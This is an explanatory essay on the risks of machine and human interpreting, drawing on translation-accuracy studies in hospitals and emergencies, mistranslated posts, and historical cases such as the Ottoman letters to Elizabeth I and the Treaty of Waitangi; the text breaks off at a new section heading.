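# The Risks of Relying on AI to Translate Between People Who Share No Language

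## How communication through an interpreter works, and what neither side can check

An interpreter conveys what one person says or writes to another when the two share no language. Interpreters work in courts, hospitals, asylum offices, trade negotiations and talks between governments. Much of the work falls to untrained people, such as a bilingual daughter at her mother's medical appointment or a colleague who once lived abroad. In the past few years, software has taken over a growing share, in earphones, on video calls and in social media feeds.

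Professionals usually keep the word "interpreter" for speech and "translator" for text. Both hold the same position between the two parties, so "interpreter" can serve for both. Whether the word should also cover software is disputed. The Professional Interpreter's *Let's Call Things by Their Real Name* (2026), a blog post, argues that interpretation is by definition human work, because a person grasps the speaker's intention, notices when something needs clarifying and answers for the result. Anja Rütten, a professor of interpreting studies in Cologne, shares much of that worry in *Machine interpreting* but accepts the label, since hardly anyone outside the profession would understand a more exact one. Here, "interpreter" on its own means a human, and "AI interpreter" or "machine interpreter" means the software.

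### The chain, and what each party can observe

A speaker says something in one language (the original), and the interpreter delivers a version of it in a second language (the rendering). The listener replies to the rendering, and the interpreter renders that reply for the speaker. Anything the two say to each other to check the interpreter's work also goes through the interpreter. For example, if the listener asks "Did you say half now?", the interpreter renders both the question and the answer.

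Both parties still pick up a good deal. The speaker knows what he said and can watch the listener's face, hear how long the interpreter speaks, and judge whether the response fits. The listener can hear whether the speaker sounds hurried or angry before she understands any of his words. A four-minute answer interpreted as "he says no" is reason for suspicion. But length is a rough guide, because languages need different numbers of words to say the same thing and a good interpreter may leave out false starts.

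Neither party can check whether the translation means the same as the original, because only the interpreter knows both languages.

### A missing "if"

Suppose a seller tells a buyer, "I can deliver by March if you pay half now," and the translation drops the "if". The buyer receives something like "I can deliver by March, and you pay half now." The date, the amount and the order of the sentence are unchanged.

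The seller has promised to deliver by March if the buyer pays now. The buyer has heard a firm delivery date and a separate payment term. She says that March suits her and that her accounts department will see to the deposit, and the interpreter renders this perfectly. The seller takes it as acceptance and asks whether they have a deal, and she says yes. He waits for the money before ordering materials, but her accounts department pays at the end of the following month, as it does with every invoice. The goods do not arrive by March. Each believes that the other broke a clear agreement, although both remember the conversation correctly.

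Nothing in the exchange would have warned them, because the buyer's answer makes sense as a reply both to what the seller said and to what she heard. A sensible reply is evidence of an accurate translation only to the extent that an error would have made such a reply less likely. To use invented figures, suppose that one translation in twenty loses a condition of this kind and the rest are accurate, and that a sensible reply follows 95% of the accurate translations and 90% of those that lose a condition. By Bayes' rule, a sensible reply then lowers the probability of an error from 5% to about 4.7%. If the errors instead turned sentences into nonsense, so that a sensible reply followed only 10% of them, the same reply would lower the probability to about 0.6%.

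So a coherent conversation rules out nonsensical translations, but not errors that sound like something a person might have said, such as a lost "not", "fifty" for "fifteen", or "will" for "may". A question whose answer depended on the missing word would have exposed the problem, but the buyer had no reason to ask the seller what would happen if the money came in April.

Fluency is weaker evidence of an accurate translation than coherence is. From it, the listener can tell that the interpreter speaks the listener's language well, but not how well the interpreter understood the speaker. An interpreter who grew up in the buyer's country and studied the seller's language for two years at school will sound fluent to the buyer even when he only half understood the seller.

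### How software does the job

Most machine interpreting still runs as a chain of three programs, which engineers call a cascade, according to Rütten. Speech recognition turns sound into text, machine translation translates the text, and a synthetic voice reads the result aloud. *Timbre-Aware LLM-based Direct Speech-to-Speech Translation Extendable to Multiple Language Pairs* (2026) traces this old design through a research system called JANUS to later projects that handled broadcast speech.

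An error can enter at any of the three stages, and the later stages tend to hide it. Suppose the seller speaks quickly and the "if" is barely audible. The recognition program outputs "I can deliver by March you pay half now". The translation program receives only this text, without the sound, and adds a comma or an "and" to make an acceptable sentence. The synthetic voice reads that sentence in the same tone as any other, so the buyer hears clear, grammatical speech with no sign that a word was misheard.

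*Listening or Reading?* (2025), a study of speech translation, states that the translation stage cannot correct transcription errors. At best, it can infer from the surrounding words that something is missing. The transcript also loses emphasis and pauses, which sometimes carry the meaning. In Italian, a yes-or-no question can use exactly the same words as a statement and differ only in intonation, so "you pay half now?" and "you pay half now" may look identical in the transcript unless the recognition program adds the question mark.

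Researchers can measure how much transcription errors harm a translation by giving the translation program a clean transcript and then an automatic one. *PiDA* (2026) reports that on Vietnamese–English recordings, the automatic transcripts lowered translation scores by between 6.79 and 10.64 points of BLEU, a 100-point measure of how far a translation's wording overlaps with a reference version. *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026) reports that three kinds of failure dominated across all the languages and models studied: output in the wrong language, missing content and deletion. A listener notices the wrong language at once but gets no sign that content is missing.

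Even when the transcript is perfect, the program can translate the wrong sense of a word or drop a clause. In the last stage, the synthesized voice can garble a name or a number. The buyer cannot tell these errors apart.

Newer systems translate speech directly into speech without intermediate text, so emphasis and intonation can in principle survive. Whether these direct models translate better depends on the language and the test. *NaijaS2ST* (2026), which covers Nigerian languages, found that direct models and language models that accept audio both outperformed the cascade. The disfluency study found that, among open-source systems, cascades did much better than direct models. A direct model removes the faulty handover from transcription to translation, but it can still lose a word, and it need not produce a transcript of the original that the speaker could read and correct.

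Machine-translated speech clearly sounds better than it used to. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) scored naturalness and translation quality separately. For speech translated out of English, an automatic measure of naturalness (on a scale of one to five) gave 4.32 to Qwen3-Omni, a language model that handles speech directly, and 2.66 and 2.41 to two cascades. The gap in naturalness was similar for translation into English, but the quality scores of the translated text were close, at 0.880 for Qwen3-Omni and 0.852 and 0.861 for the cascades. Someone judging by sound alone would therefore think Qwen3-Omni translated much better than the cascades, when it translated only slightly better.

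Tone was one of the few things the parties could observe for themselves, but it is becoming less useful. Google's announcement of its current speech model, *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, advertises that the output keeps the speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch. This makes a conversation much more pleasant, but it also means that a confident speaker sounds confident in translation even when the translated words are wrong.

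Live translation also has a timing problem. The Google model runs a few seconds behind the speaker, and Google describes a trade-off between waiting for context, which improves quality, and translating immediately, which keeps pace. The seller's sentence puts the promise before the condition, so a fast system may translate "I can deliver by March" as a flat commitment before the seller reaches the "if". Japanese normally puts the condition first, so the translation should start with the payment, which the seller has not mentioned yet. Human simultaneous interpreters face the same problem, but in a small meeting they can also stop and ask.

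Written text needs only the middle stage, and its history explains why machine output reads so well. Yao (2026), in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*, recalls that the 2006 version owed much of its fluency to language models that captured how often words and short phrases occur. In the textbook form of such systems, the program receives a foreign sentence f and searches for the sentence e with the highest value of

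P(e) × P(f | e).

The first factor measures how ordinary the translation e looks in the target language, without reference to the original f. The second measures how well f corresponds to e. A sentence as ordinary as "I can deliver by March and you pay half now" can score very high on the first factor and be chosen despite a middling score on the second.

Google moved to neural networks in 2016 and now uses its Gemini models. A large language model writes a translation piece by piece, choosing a likely continuation based on the original and the words so far. It can use far more context than the old programs, which helps with idiom and slang. The two factors are no longer so clearly separate, but a model trained so extensively to produce plausible sentences will usually produce one, even when it has lost part of the original.

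### Use in late 2026

Live translation in earphones is now an ordinary consumer feature. Apple (2026) announced in September that it works across the whole AirPods range, which includes a new pair at €149. The wearer hears the other person's words in translation. According to Apple's *Use Live Translation with your AirPods*, the iPhone shows the wearer's translated reply as text or plays it aloud, unless the other person has suitable earphones too. The same page warns that outputs may be inaccurate and advises users to check important information, which is hard for someone who speaks only one of the two languages. Google's version works with any headphones in more than 70 languages. Kapur (2026), in *Google Translate rolls out new upgrades for iOS and Android*, adds that iPhone users can now listen through the phone's earpiece too, and that more than a third of live sessions last over five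 minutes.

Reviewers have been less enthusiastic about translation earbuds than the makers have. Egbon (2026), in *How Do Translation Earbuds Actually Work?*, tells buyers to lower their expectations of accuracy in real use. The makers also publish some limits. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) lists difficulty detecting the language when speakers have non-native accents, use similar languages or switch languages quickly. The synthetic voice can also get stuck on one speaker when several people talk in rapid turns, so a listener may credit a remark to the wrong person.

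AI speech translation has spread quickly in calls and meetings. On 27 January, Google opened speech translation in Meet, its video-call service, to business customers on selected plans (Google, 2026). It then handled five languages and translated only to and from English. In June, Google began a private preview with more than 70 languages in over 2,000 combinations and promised a broader release later in the year. OpenAI sells developers a live translation model for $0.034 a minute, or about $2 an hour, and Deutsche Telekom is testing it for customer calls. According to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), the model accepts more than 70 languages but produces only 13, so many callers could be understood but not hear the answer in their own language.

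These products often keep little record that could help settle a later dispute. Which?'s *We tested Apple's Live Translation feature* found that users cannot save conversations in Apple's app, and Google's *Learn about Speech Translation* states that Meet saves no audio. This is good for privacy, but it would leave the seller and the buyer with no record to check in April.

AI translation reaches the most people through text and video. Yao reports that more than a billion people a month ask Google for translation help, across almost 250 languages and about a trillion words. X has extended automatic translation by its own model, Grok, to all users worldwide, Social Media Today reported. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, told investors during Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that over half a billion users on each of Facebook and Instagram watch AI-translated videos every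 week. According to Meta (2025), the dubbing imitates the creator's voice and, if the creator wishes, matches the lip movements to the new words. By July 2026 it covered 14 languages on Instagram. Meta labels the translated videos, and viewers can switch to the original.

Most of this communication is one-way. If a viewer never replies, the speaker cannot notice a misunderstanding, even by the weak test of whether the conversation stays coherent. A flaw in one of these models can also affect a very large audience at once.

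For many people, though, the alternative to an AI interpreter is no interpreter. The ride-hailing company Grab is testing Google's model for calls between drivers and travellers, who make over 10 million voice calls a month through its service. People would not hire a professional interpreter to arrange a pickup. In Google's *Transform your headphones into a live personal translator on iOS*, an employee says that family dinners where aunts and uncles chatted in Punjabi felt like a film without subtitles. Yao mentions job interviews among the longer conversations that people could not have before. A lot of what people translate also carries little risk, since Google's users translate "thank you" more often than any other phrase.

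## What counts as a faithful translation, and how often humans and machines make honest errors

The interpreter who left out the seller's "if" meant no harm. Other interpreters change a message out of habit, to spare someone's feelings, or for money, and each of these causes needs a different remedy.

A translation is faithful if it lets the listener draw the conclusions and make the decisions that someone who understood the original would. Matching the words is neither necessary nor enough. A faithful translation also keeps any rudeness, vagueness or lies in the original.

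Suppose the seller says: "I can deliver by March if you pay half now, and your last payment was disgracefully late." The buyer might hear any of these:

| Rendering | What the buyer hears | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "I can deliver by March if you pay half now, and your last payment was disgracefully late." | The offer, the condition and the anger all arrived. |
| Honest error | "I can deliver by May if you pay half now, and your last payment was disgracefully late." | The interpreter misheard the month. |
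| Distortion | "I hope to deliver by March if you pay half now, and your last payment was disgracefully late." | The interpreter has weakened the seller's promises all afternoon, perhaps without noticing. |
| Filtering | "I can deliver by March if you pay half now." | The interpreter left out the insult. |
| Exploitation | "I can deliver by March if you pay sixty per cent now, and your last payment was disgracefully late." | The interpreter is handling the payment and means to keep the difference. |

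Honest error, distortion and filtering produce different patterns over many sentences. Honest errors scatter, sometimes hurting the seller and sometimes the buyer. Distortion pushes the meaning in the same direction each time, whether or not anyone intends it. Filtering removes or softens a certain kind of content, such as insults or bad news. Whether a change is exploitation depends on whom it serves, not on its form. If a rival manufacturer is paying the interpreter to make the seller sound unreliable, "I hope to deliver" is both distortion and exploitation.

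A single sentence is seldom enough to show whether an error was honest or deliberate. "May" for "March" looks like a slip, and a dishonest interpreter would call it one. Ten wrong dates are better evidence, because if each mistake were equally likely to help either side, all ten would favour the same side only about once in 500 times. There is also no sharp line between distortion and filtering, since someone who tones down every insult is changing the message in one direction too.

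### Can an interpreter simply repeat what was said?

Courts commonly want an interpreter to be a conduit who repeats everything in the other language and adds nothing. The American model code for court interpreters, which Mikkelson (2008) quotes in *Evolving Views of the Court Interpreter's Role*, forbids "altering, omitting, or adding anything" and also forbids explanations. Judges sometimes simplify this to an order to translate verbatim, and some have compared interpreters to phonographs and transmission belts.

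The rule keeps interpreters from influencing a case. A lawyer may phrase a question to catch a witness in a contradiction, and an interpreter who clarifies it, even just to be helpful, favors the witness. An interpreter who softens a defendant's swearing changes what the jury thinks of him.

Researchers who studied interpreters at work came to doubt that anyone can be a mere conduit for other people's words. Cecilia Wadensjö (1998, summarised by Mikkelson) described interpreted conversation as three-party talk in which the interpreter takes an active part. Jacobsen (2003) found that Danish court interpreters concentrated on what they thought the speaker meant and were prepared to add words to convey it. Words rarely have exact equivalents in another language, so an interpreter has to choose between imperfect ones, and the literal choice can be badly wrong. Mikkelson cites a case in which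 an interpreter translated an African-language word literally as "arrow" when the speaker meant a gun, which led to a wrongful acquittal.

Under the model code, word-for-word renderings are inappropriate when they distort the meaning. Mikkelson complains that many monolingual judges and lawyers overlook this. Morris (1993) described the same dispute fifteen years earlier in *The interlingual interpreter*. Interpreters argued that literal renderings can mislead, and lawyers accused them of using their own words.

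A literal translation can hide a polite refusal. Suppose the seller asks a Japanese buyer for half the money in advance, and she answers *maemuki ni kentō shimasu*. In Japanese business talk, this is often a courteous no, but word for word it means roughly "we will consider it in a positive spirit". A seller who hears only the literal translation may well go home and order materials.

Suppose a buyer says in Japanese that she will consider an offer "in a positive spirit", which often means no. An interpreter who translates this literally leaves the seller with the wrong idea. One who says "no" conveys the likely meaning but loses the courtesy and the buyer's room to change her mind. He may also be wrong, because some people who say this do consider the offer. Neither translation is quite faithful. A seller who knew Japanese would have concluded "probably not, and I should not press her",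 so the best English translation is something equally evasive, such as "We'll see what we can do." If the listener's language has no such phrase, the interpreter can translate the words literally and tell both sides that they often mean no.

So the conduit view describes the work poorly, but it is still useful as a restraint on interpreters. Some scholars would drop the restraint too. Barsky (1996), writing about asylum hearings, wanted interpreters to question claimants and improve their stories. Fenton (2001) replied that such an interpreter would appear to be one of the people deciding the case, which seems right.

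Mikkelson lists questions for interpreters to ask themselves before stepping in, including whether the misunderstanding would still arise if the two people shared a language. This question works well on the examples here. A Japanese seller would have understood the buyer, so the interpreter should clear up the misunderstanding. But the interpreter should leave a lawyer's trick question confusing, because it would confuse a witness in any language. Mikkelson also allows interpreters more latitude when the parties are cooperating, as a lawyer and client are, than in cross-examination.

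An AI interpreter has to make this choice too. If it outputs "we will consider it in a positive spirit", it has taken the literal option. Lopez Vera (2026), in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, objects that a human can ask what the speaker meant or admit to being unsure, while software makes good and bad output look equally certain. Developers could build in a warning about doubtful phrases, but the warning still has to reach the user.

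### How often human interpreters make mistakes

The most useful figures come from a 2012 study by Flores and colleagues, who examined recordings of 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to the two largest children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. Professional interpreters worked at 20 visits and untrained ones, such as relatives or staff, at 27. The other ten had no interpreter, and people presumably relied on what they knew of each other's language.

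The researchers counted 1,884 errors, or about 33 a visit, and judged that 18% of them, or about six a visit, could have affected the patient's care. That share was 12% for professional interpreters, 22% for untrained ones and 20% with no interpreter.

*Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, a review of hospital studies, breaks the errors down by type. Omissions were common in every group, at 42% for professionals, 46% for untrained interpreters and 54% with no interpreter. "False fluency", the use of a wrong or non-existent word, varied more between groups, at 14% for professionals, 32% for untrained interpreters and 36% with no interpreter.

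Training mattered far more than years of experience, which made no significant difference. Professional interpreters with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors a visit, of which 2% were potentially harmful. Those with less training made 33, of which 12% were potentially harmful. Multiplying these figures gives roughly one potentially harmful error every four visits for the well-trained interpreters and four every visit for the others. This calculation is crude, and only 20 visits had a professional interpreter.

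A comparison between AI and "a human interpreter" therefore means little unless we know how much training the interpreter had. A professional with a few weeks' training may be closer in accuracy to a bilingual cousin than to a professional with 100 hours of training.

### Machine translation in hospitals

Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, tested the written instructions that families take home from Seattle Children's Hospital. They had professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translate 34 sets that staff had issued into four languages. Other professional translators then graded the results in 148 passages of about 30 to 80 words, without knowing which translations were the machine's. An error counted as "clinically impactful" if it could delay or impair care or harm the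 patient. In one example, an instruction to check the position of a feeding tube referred instead to a "test tube". In another, "changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry".

*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) tested spoken translation with 14 passages from recordings of real doctors, including every "um" and unfinished sentence. A researcher read the passages aloud to Google Translate on an iPhone in early 2026, while one trained interpreter per language worked from the recordings. Professional translators then translated all the results back into English, and a clinician judged which errors mattered medically.

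Both studies used passages of broadly similar length, so their results can share a table, although the two teams judged severity differently. The figures are the percentage of passages with an error that could affect care:

| Language | Text, Azure (Martos and colleagues) | Text, professional (Martos and colleagues) | Speech, Google Translate (Feinberg and colleagues) | Speech, trained interpreter (Feinberg and colleagues) |
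|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 14% | 0% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 14% | 7% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | – | – |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | – | – |
| Amharic | – | – | 29% | 21% |
| Arabic | – | – | 36% | 0% |
| Swahili | – | – | 50% | 0% |
| Burmese | – | – | 57% | 0% |

Azure did as well as professional translators in Spanish but was almost useless in Somali. When Martos and colleagues looked at whole sets of instructions, they found at least one clinically impactful error in 20 of the 34 professional Chinese translations, compared with 30 of the 34 by Azure.

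The speech figures are less reliable. Each language was tested on only 14 passages, so a single passage changes the result by seven points, and the one interpreter may not be typical. The Amharic interpreter made linguistic errors in nine passages, compared with six for the app, though slightly fewer errors that mattered medically. Back-translation can also introduce errors. But these problems don't easily explain the overall gap between 33.3% for the app and 4.8% for the interpreters. The app did worse even than interpreters with modest credentials, who had completed four-week courses and held no national certification.

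One of the app's errors was especially dangerous because it sounded reasonable. A doctor told a patient to do something "every morning even if you don't have a headache", and the app translated this as "if you don't have a headache every morning".

Scripted speech in a major language gives much better results. In *Evaluating LingualAI*, Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026) compared their own app with certified interpreters. Both translated actors' lines from simulated ear, nose and throat appointments, working between English and Spanish, and bilingual clinicians rated the recordings out of five. The app scored 4.70 for meaning and the interpreters 4.82, a difference within the margin the researchers had set in advance for calling them equivalent. For fluency, the app scored 3.72 against 4.86, so it sounded less accurate than it was. However, the raters did not agree closely with one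 another, and the scripts left out the interruptions and half-sentences that Feinberg and colleagues kept in.

Large language models have done well on written Spanish. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026), doctors and medical interpreters judged Claude Sonnet's translations of 100 sets of instructions accurate.

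Results for other languages are mixed. Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, ran four short texts through three tools in September 2024. Professional translators found potentially harmful content in two Albanian texts and one Portuguese text from each of Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot. They found none in ChatGPT-4's translations, or in any tool's Vietnamese translations. This is encouraging for ChatGPT-4, but with only twelve translations per tool, the difference between three flagged texts and none could easily be due to chance. The Seattle hospital had chosen Azure's specialised translation program partly because its staff feared that a language model would invent things, and these results do not support that choice.

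Similar errors can also produce very different error rates, depending on what researchers count. *Beyond translation*, a 2026 review, reports a study by Kong and colleagues (2025) in which ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate got over 90% of sentences right in both Spanish and Chinese. This can be consistent with Azure making errors in 52% of Chinese passages, because if 95% of sentences are right and errors occur independently, more than half of 15-sentence leaflets will contain at least one mistake. Martos and colleagues add that most earlier studies used standardised, carefully edited instructions, which are easier to translate than what busy staff write.

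The Kong study also found lower accuracy in Russian. ChatGPT-4 translated about 89% of sentences accurately and Google 80%, and up to 6% of the sets of instructions contained potentially harmful errors. Correctness also varied significantly by language in an evaluation of 400 GPT-4o translations of radiology reports, according to *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic* (2026). Readers generally found the translations easy to read, but some contained potentially harmful errors.

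### What readers would have done in an earthquake

Expert grading shows whether a translation is accurate, but not what a reader would do with it. Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym (2026), in *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging*, measured the reader's decision directly. They had ChatGPT-4o translate earthquake instructions from the Australian state of Victoria's website into Chinese and Spanish. They then asked translation students who spoke those languages natively what the instructions meant, showing them only the translations.

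The English instruction was not to use a doorway unless you know it is strong and load-bearing. The Spanish version used *puerta*, which normally means a door, and only 44% of the Spanish readers understood that they should not shelter under the frame. Others thought they should not open a door or walk through one. The Chinese version of "drop to the ground" was worse, because about half of the answers accepted a face-down position that could be dangerous in an earthquake. The researchers considered both errors life-endangering.

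Other flaws did little harm. The Chinese translation of "take cover" used a word that usually means giving covering fire in battle, yet 94% of readers understood that they should get under something solid. This clumsy word choice meets the definition of a faithful rendering, although the ordinary word *puerta* does not. The translation of "proceed cautiously", an instruction to drivers for when the shaking stops, misled 73% of the Spanish readers, but they would only have stayed where they were.

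These percentages are not error rates for ChatGPT, because the researchers cut the text from 892 words to 442 to concentrate the passages that looked wrong. They also found that some errors from October 2024 had gone by April 2025, when the model correctly translated "doorway" as the frame of a door, but the dangerous mistranslation of "drop" remained. The problem was partly in the English, since "drop, cover, hold on" is a good slogan but doesn't explain how to drop or what to hold.

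### Where "33 to 60%" comes from

A much more alarming figure has circulated in the press. Voss (2026), in *AI Translation Hallucination Hits 60%, Risks Patients*, wrote that language models hallucinate in translation at rates between 33% and nearly 60%. In this field, a hallucination is output detached from the original text or from the instruction to translate it.

The figure comes from research at the Chinese company Alibaba and Tianjin University, but it does not describe ordinary translation. In *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had four models each translate about four million English texts, which produced some 16 million translations into 11 languages. Three other models then searched these for hallucinations, and professional linguists checked the results and confirmed 5,435 cases.

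The researchers built a test from the English originals of those cases, so at least one model had already failed on every sentence in it. They then gave the test to 17 models. The best models failed on about 33% of it, most of the others on up to 58%, and one small model on 84%. The test is useful for comparing models on hard material, but its failure rates give almost no indication of how often an ordinary user will encounter a hallucination.

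The original collection gives a better estimate of the rate. It had 5,435 confirmed cases in 16 million translations, or about one in 3,000. The rate was highest for texts under 50 characters, at about one in 400 (0.24%). The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the models used to find these cases will have missed some.

But one in 3,000 is not the rate of honest errors either, because the researchers counted only four things: text left untranslated, text in the wrong language, meaningless repetition and invented additions. They would not have counted a lost "if", a wrong month or a mistranslated doorway. For two of the four original models, about two-thirds of the hallucinations were in the wrong language. Invented additions are harder to spot. One model translated "I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" into Chinese and added that the speaker had bought it on Tmall, a Chinese shopping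 site.

### Two mistranslated posts

Even a rare error can do great harm if the wrong person reads it. In October 2017, a Palestinian building worker in the West Bank posted a photograph on Facebook of himself next to a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police, who knew that attackers had used bulldozers before, arrested the man and questioned him for several hours before releasing him.

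The Professional Interpreter retells the case in *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026). Citing reports from the time, it adds that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The blog campaigns against replacing interpreters with software, but the story does not depend on its opinions. Facebook acknowledged the error and apologised.

In July 2025, Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, expressed his condolences in Kannada, the state's main language, after the actress B. Saroja Devi died. Meta's automatic translation turned his message into an English statement that Siddaramaiah himself had died. He complained publicly, and Meta apologised.

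Both look like honest errors, since nothing suggests that anyone wanted these results. The greeting would be a case of distortion if the software tended to translate Arabic as threatening, but only many translations of similar posts could show that. Millions of people in Karnataka could read the original, and the chief minister was alive and able to object, whereas the building worker had to explain himself to police who had relied on the translation.

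### Compared with the help people would really have had

Most of these studies compare software with professionals, whom many patients never see. *Linguistic Barriers in U.S. Neuropsychological Assessment*, a 2026 review, reports that professionals interpreted at only 15% of medical encounters with a language barrier before certification standards arrived in the mid-1990s. Untrained people, sometimes the patient's own children, helped at 39%, and 46% had no language help. Professional interpreting has since become more common, but in some regions untrained people still handled up to half of interpreted encounters in the early 2010s.

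Written translation is even scarcer. The emergency-department study by Wu and colleagues cites a finding that only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in that language. Professional translation usually takes days, which is too long for a patient going home that night.

Lopez Vera worries that hospitals will come to accept AI as a substitute for qualified interpreters, which is a fair concern about a hospital's budget. She expressly sets aside whether AI is better than no interpreter, but that is the question that matters for the patient going home tonight.

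For written Spanish, it is fairly clear that software has matched professional translators on errors that affect care, so using it is much better than leaving a sheet in English. The best tool also looks promising for Portuguese, but the evidence is thin. For spoken Spanish, a trained interpreter is still safer when people talk as they normally do.

None of these studies directly compared software with a bilingual relative, so it is harder to say which translates better. If untrained interpreters made errors at the average rate in the Massachusetts recordings, they would have made about seven potentially harmful errors per visit. Current software can probably do at least as well in Spanish, though a relative can stop the doctor and ask what he meant.

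In emergencies, the alternative to machine translation is often no translation. The Victorian website had no official translation of its earthquake instructions, although it offered general emergency information in 40 languages. The United States National Weather Service paused its AI-assisted translations in April 2025 when a contract lapsed. That system had cut the time its Spanish-speaking forecasters needed for a hurricane bulletin from an hour to under ten minutes. Even a flawed hurricane warning is worth having, but an instruction to lie face down in an earthquake is not, so a bilingual person should check such standing instructions in advance.

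For Somali, Swahili and Burmese, the tested software was bad enough that having no translation might sometimes be safer. A Somali-speaking mother handed an English sheet knows she cannot read it and can look for someone who can. She may simply follow a Somali one, and 33 of Azure's 34 Somali sheets contained at least one error that could affect her child's care. The awkward wording may have offered some protection, since graders gave the Somali only 2.1 out of 5 for fluency and many readers would have been suspicious. A newer, more fluent model may well make fewer mistakes in Somali, but readers will also lose that protection.

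## Distortion: when the message is changed in one direction

In 1579, Murad III, the sultan of the Ottoman Empire, began writing to Elizabeth I of England about trade. He addressed her in Turkish as a loyal subordinate, but the translations sent to London addressed her as a fellow monarch. These changes all raised her rank, whereas honest errors would have raised it in some places and lowered it in others.

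### How a province became a kingdom

The Ottoman court issued its letters in Turkish with a Latin version, according to Memorients' *Princely Authority and Sovereignty on Paper* (2022). The historian Bernard Lewis, in *From Babel to Dragoman*, a lecture from 1998, describes Italian translations instead. The changes are of the same kind in both languages:

| In the Turkish | What it meant | In the translation |
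|---|---|---|
| *wilāyet* of England | A governorship. The sultan's own title listed thirteen of them. | Latin *Regni*, "kingdom" |
| *ubudiyet* and *rikkiyet* | The subservience and servitude that the queen had supposedly declared | Italian *sincera amicizia*, "sincere friendship" |
| "firm-footed on the path of devotion and fidelity" | An overlord's formula for a tributary | A hope for continued friendship |
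| "may her end be good" | A hope that she would become a Muslim before she died | Missing from the Latin address of September 1580 |

Some signs of rank were outside the text and did not have to be translated. The first letter was to travel in a satin bag with a silver capsule, which the Ottomans used for minor rulers such as Caucasian princes. Later letters came in brocade and gold. But someone in London would have had to know Ottoman customs to understand what the bag meant.

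### Did the softening deceive the two courts or help them?

In the radio interview *Bernard Lewis discusses the history of interpreters* (Levantine Heritage), Lewis called this "a pattern of systematic purposive mistranslation". The evidence that it was systematic is good, because the changes go in the same direction across several documents and two languages.

The evidence that translators distorted messages on purpose is weaker. Memorients suggests that the court translator, Mustafa Beg, embellished one Latin address because he wanted favours from the queen. The embassies' interpreters, known as dragomans, were local people who softened messages because they feared the Ottoman authorities. Lewis reports that they would turn an ambassador's severe message to an official into a humble plea.

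Lewis shows no Turkish version of any letter from Elizabeth, but he says one may "safely assume" that the translators turned her goodwill into submission. This is plausible, but she supplied some of the flattery herself, addressing Murad as "Most renowned Caesar" and "Most invincible Imperial Majesty".

The case for softening is that perhaps no honest wording would have suited both rulers. Lewis says that treating Elizabeth as an equal would have been inconceivable to the Ottomans, and she would have disliked reading about her servitude. He also says that the dragomans made communication possible. They did, but mainly because so few other people knew both languages, which doesn't show that they had to soften anything. The kings of France and Poland kept up relations despite receiving similar Turkish titles, but this is weak evidence that softening was unnecessary if they too read softened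 translations.

A distortion matters if a faithful translation would have changed someone's decisions. English merchants were allowed to trade under either version, so the compliments hardly mattered for that purpose. But the queen may have misjudged how secure the permission was, since a sultan can more easily withdraw a favour from a devoted follower than break an agreement with an equal.

The softening did much more harm when an ambassador wanted to make a threat. A warning translated as a plea fails, and the ambassador may not find out until the other side ignores it. The softening probably helped the two courts exchange greetings, but it made serious disagreements harder to settle. Most European powers eventually trained their own young men in Turkish because they no longer trusted the dragomans.

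### Sovereignty and *kawanatanga*

Lewis thought mistranslated treaties were perhaps more dangerous than mistranslated letters. The Treaty of Waitangi, which Britain and Māori chiefs signed in New Zealand in 1840, is the best-known example.

William Hobson, the British representative, gave the missionary Henry Williams an English draft on 4 February. Williams and his son Edward translated it into Māori overnight, and the first chiefs signed on 6 February. More than 500 eventually signed, all but 39 of them on a Māori text.

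In the first article of the English version, the chiefs gave the Crown "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty". In the Māori version, they gave it *kawanatanga*. This word comes from *kawana*, a Māori form of "governor", and many chiefs would have known it from missionary translations of the Bible, in which Pontius Pilate is a *kawana*. The second article guaranteed the chiefs possession of their lands, forests and fisheries in English, but in Māori it guaranteed them *tino rangatiratanga*, full chieftainship, over their lands, villages and treasures.

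The British thought they had acquired sovereignty and promised to respect property. The chiefs had good reason to think they had kept their own authority and accepted a governor who would control the unruly British settlers. In 2014, the Waitangi Tribunal, a commission that investigates Māori claims against the Crown, concluded that the chiefs who signed in February 1840 had not ceded sovereignty, but the government maintained that the Crown holds sovereignty today.

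Historians still disagree about whether Williams meant to mislead anyone. The evidence against him is that better words existed. He had worked on the 1835 document in which a group of northern chiefs declared their independence, and its Māori text used *kingitanga* and *mana* for sovereign power. Few chiefs would have signed away their *mana*, and Claudia Orange argued in her 1987 history of the treaty that Williams probably chose wording that would get it signed.

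In his defence, Henry Williams had only one night to translate the Treaty of Waitangi into Māori. He later said he had avoided English expressions with no Māori equivalent while keeping the spirit of the treaty. He also believed that British rule would protect Māori from the settlers. Ned Fletcher (2022) has argued that the men who drafted the English text expected Māori to go on governing themselves. If so, the two versions differ less than they appear to.

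Both changes made the treaty easier for a chief to accept, though two key terms are too few to prove a pattern. The translation was unfaithful whatever Williams intended, because a chief who understood the English might well have refused to sign. This is the important difference from Murad's letters, where the trade would probably have gone ahead anyway.

### Telling a slant from scattered mistakes

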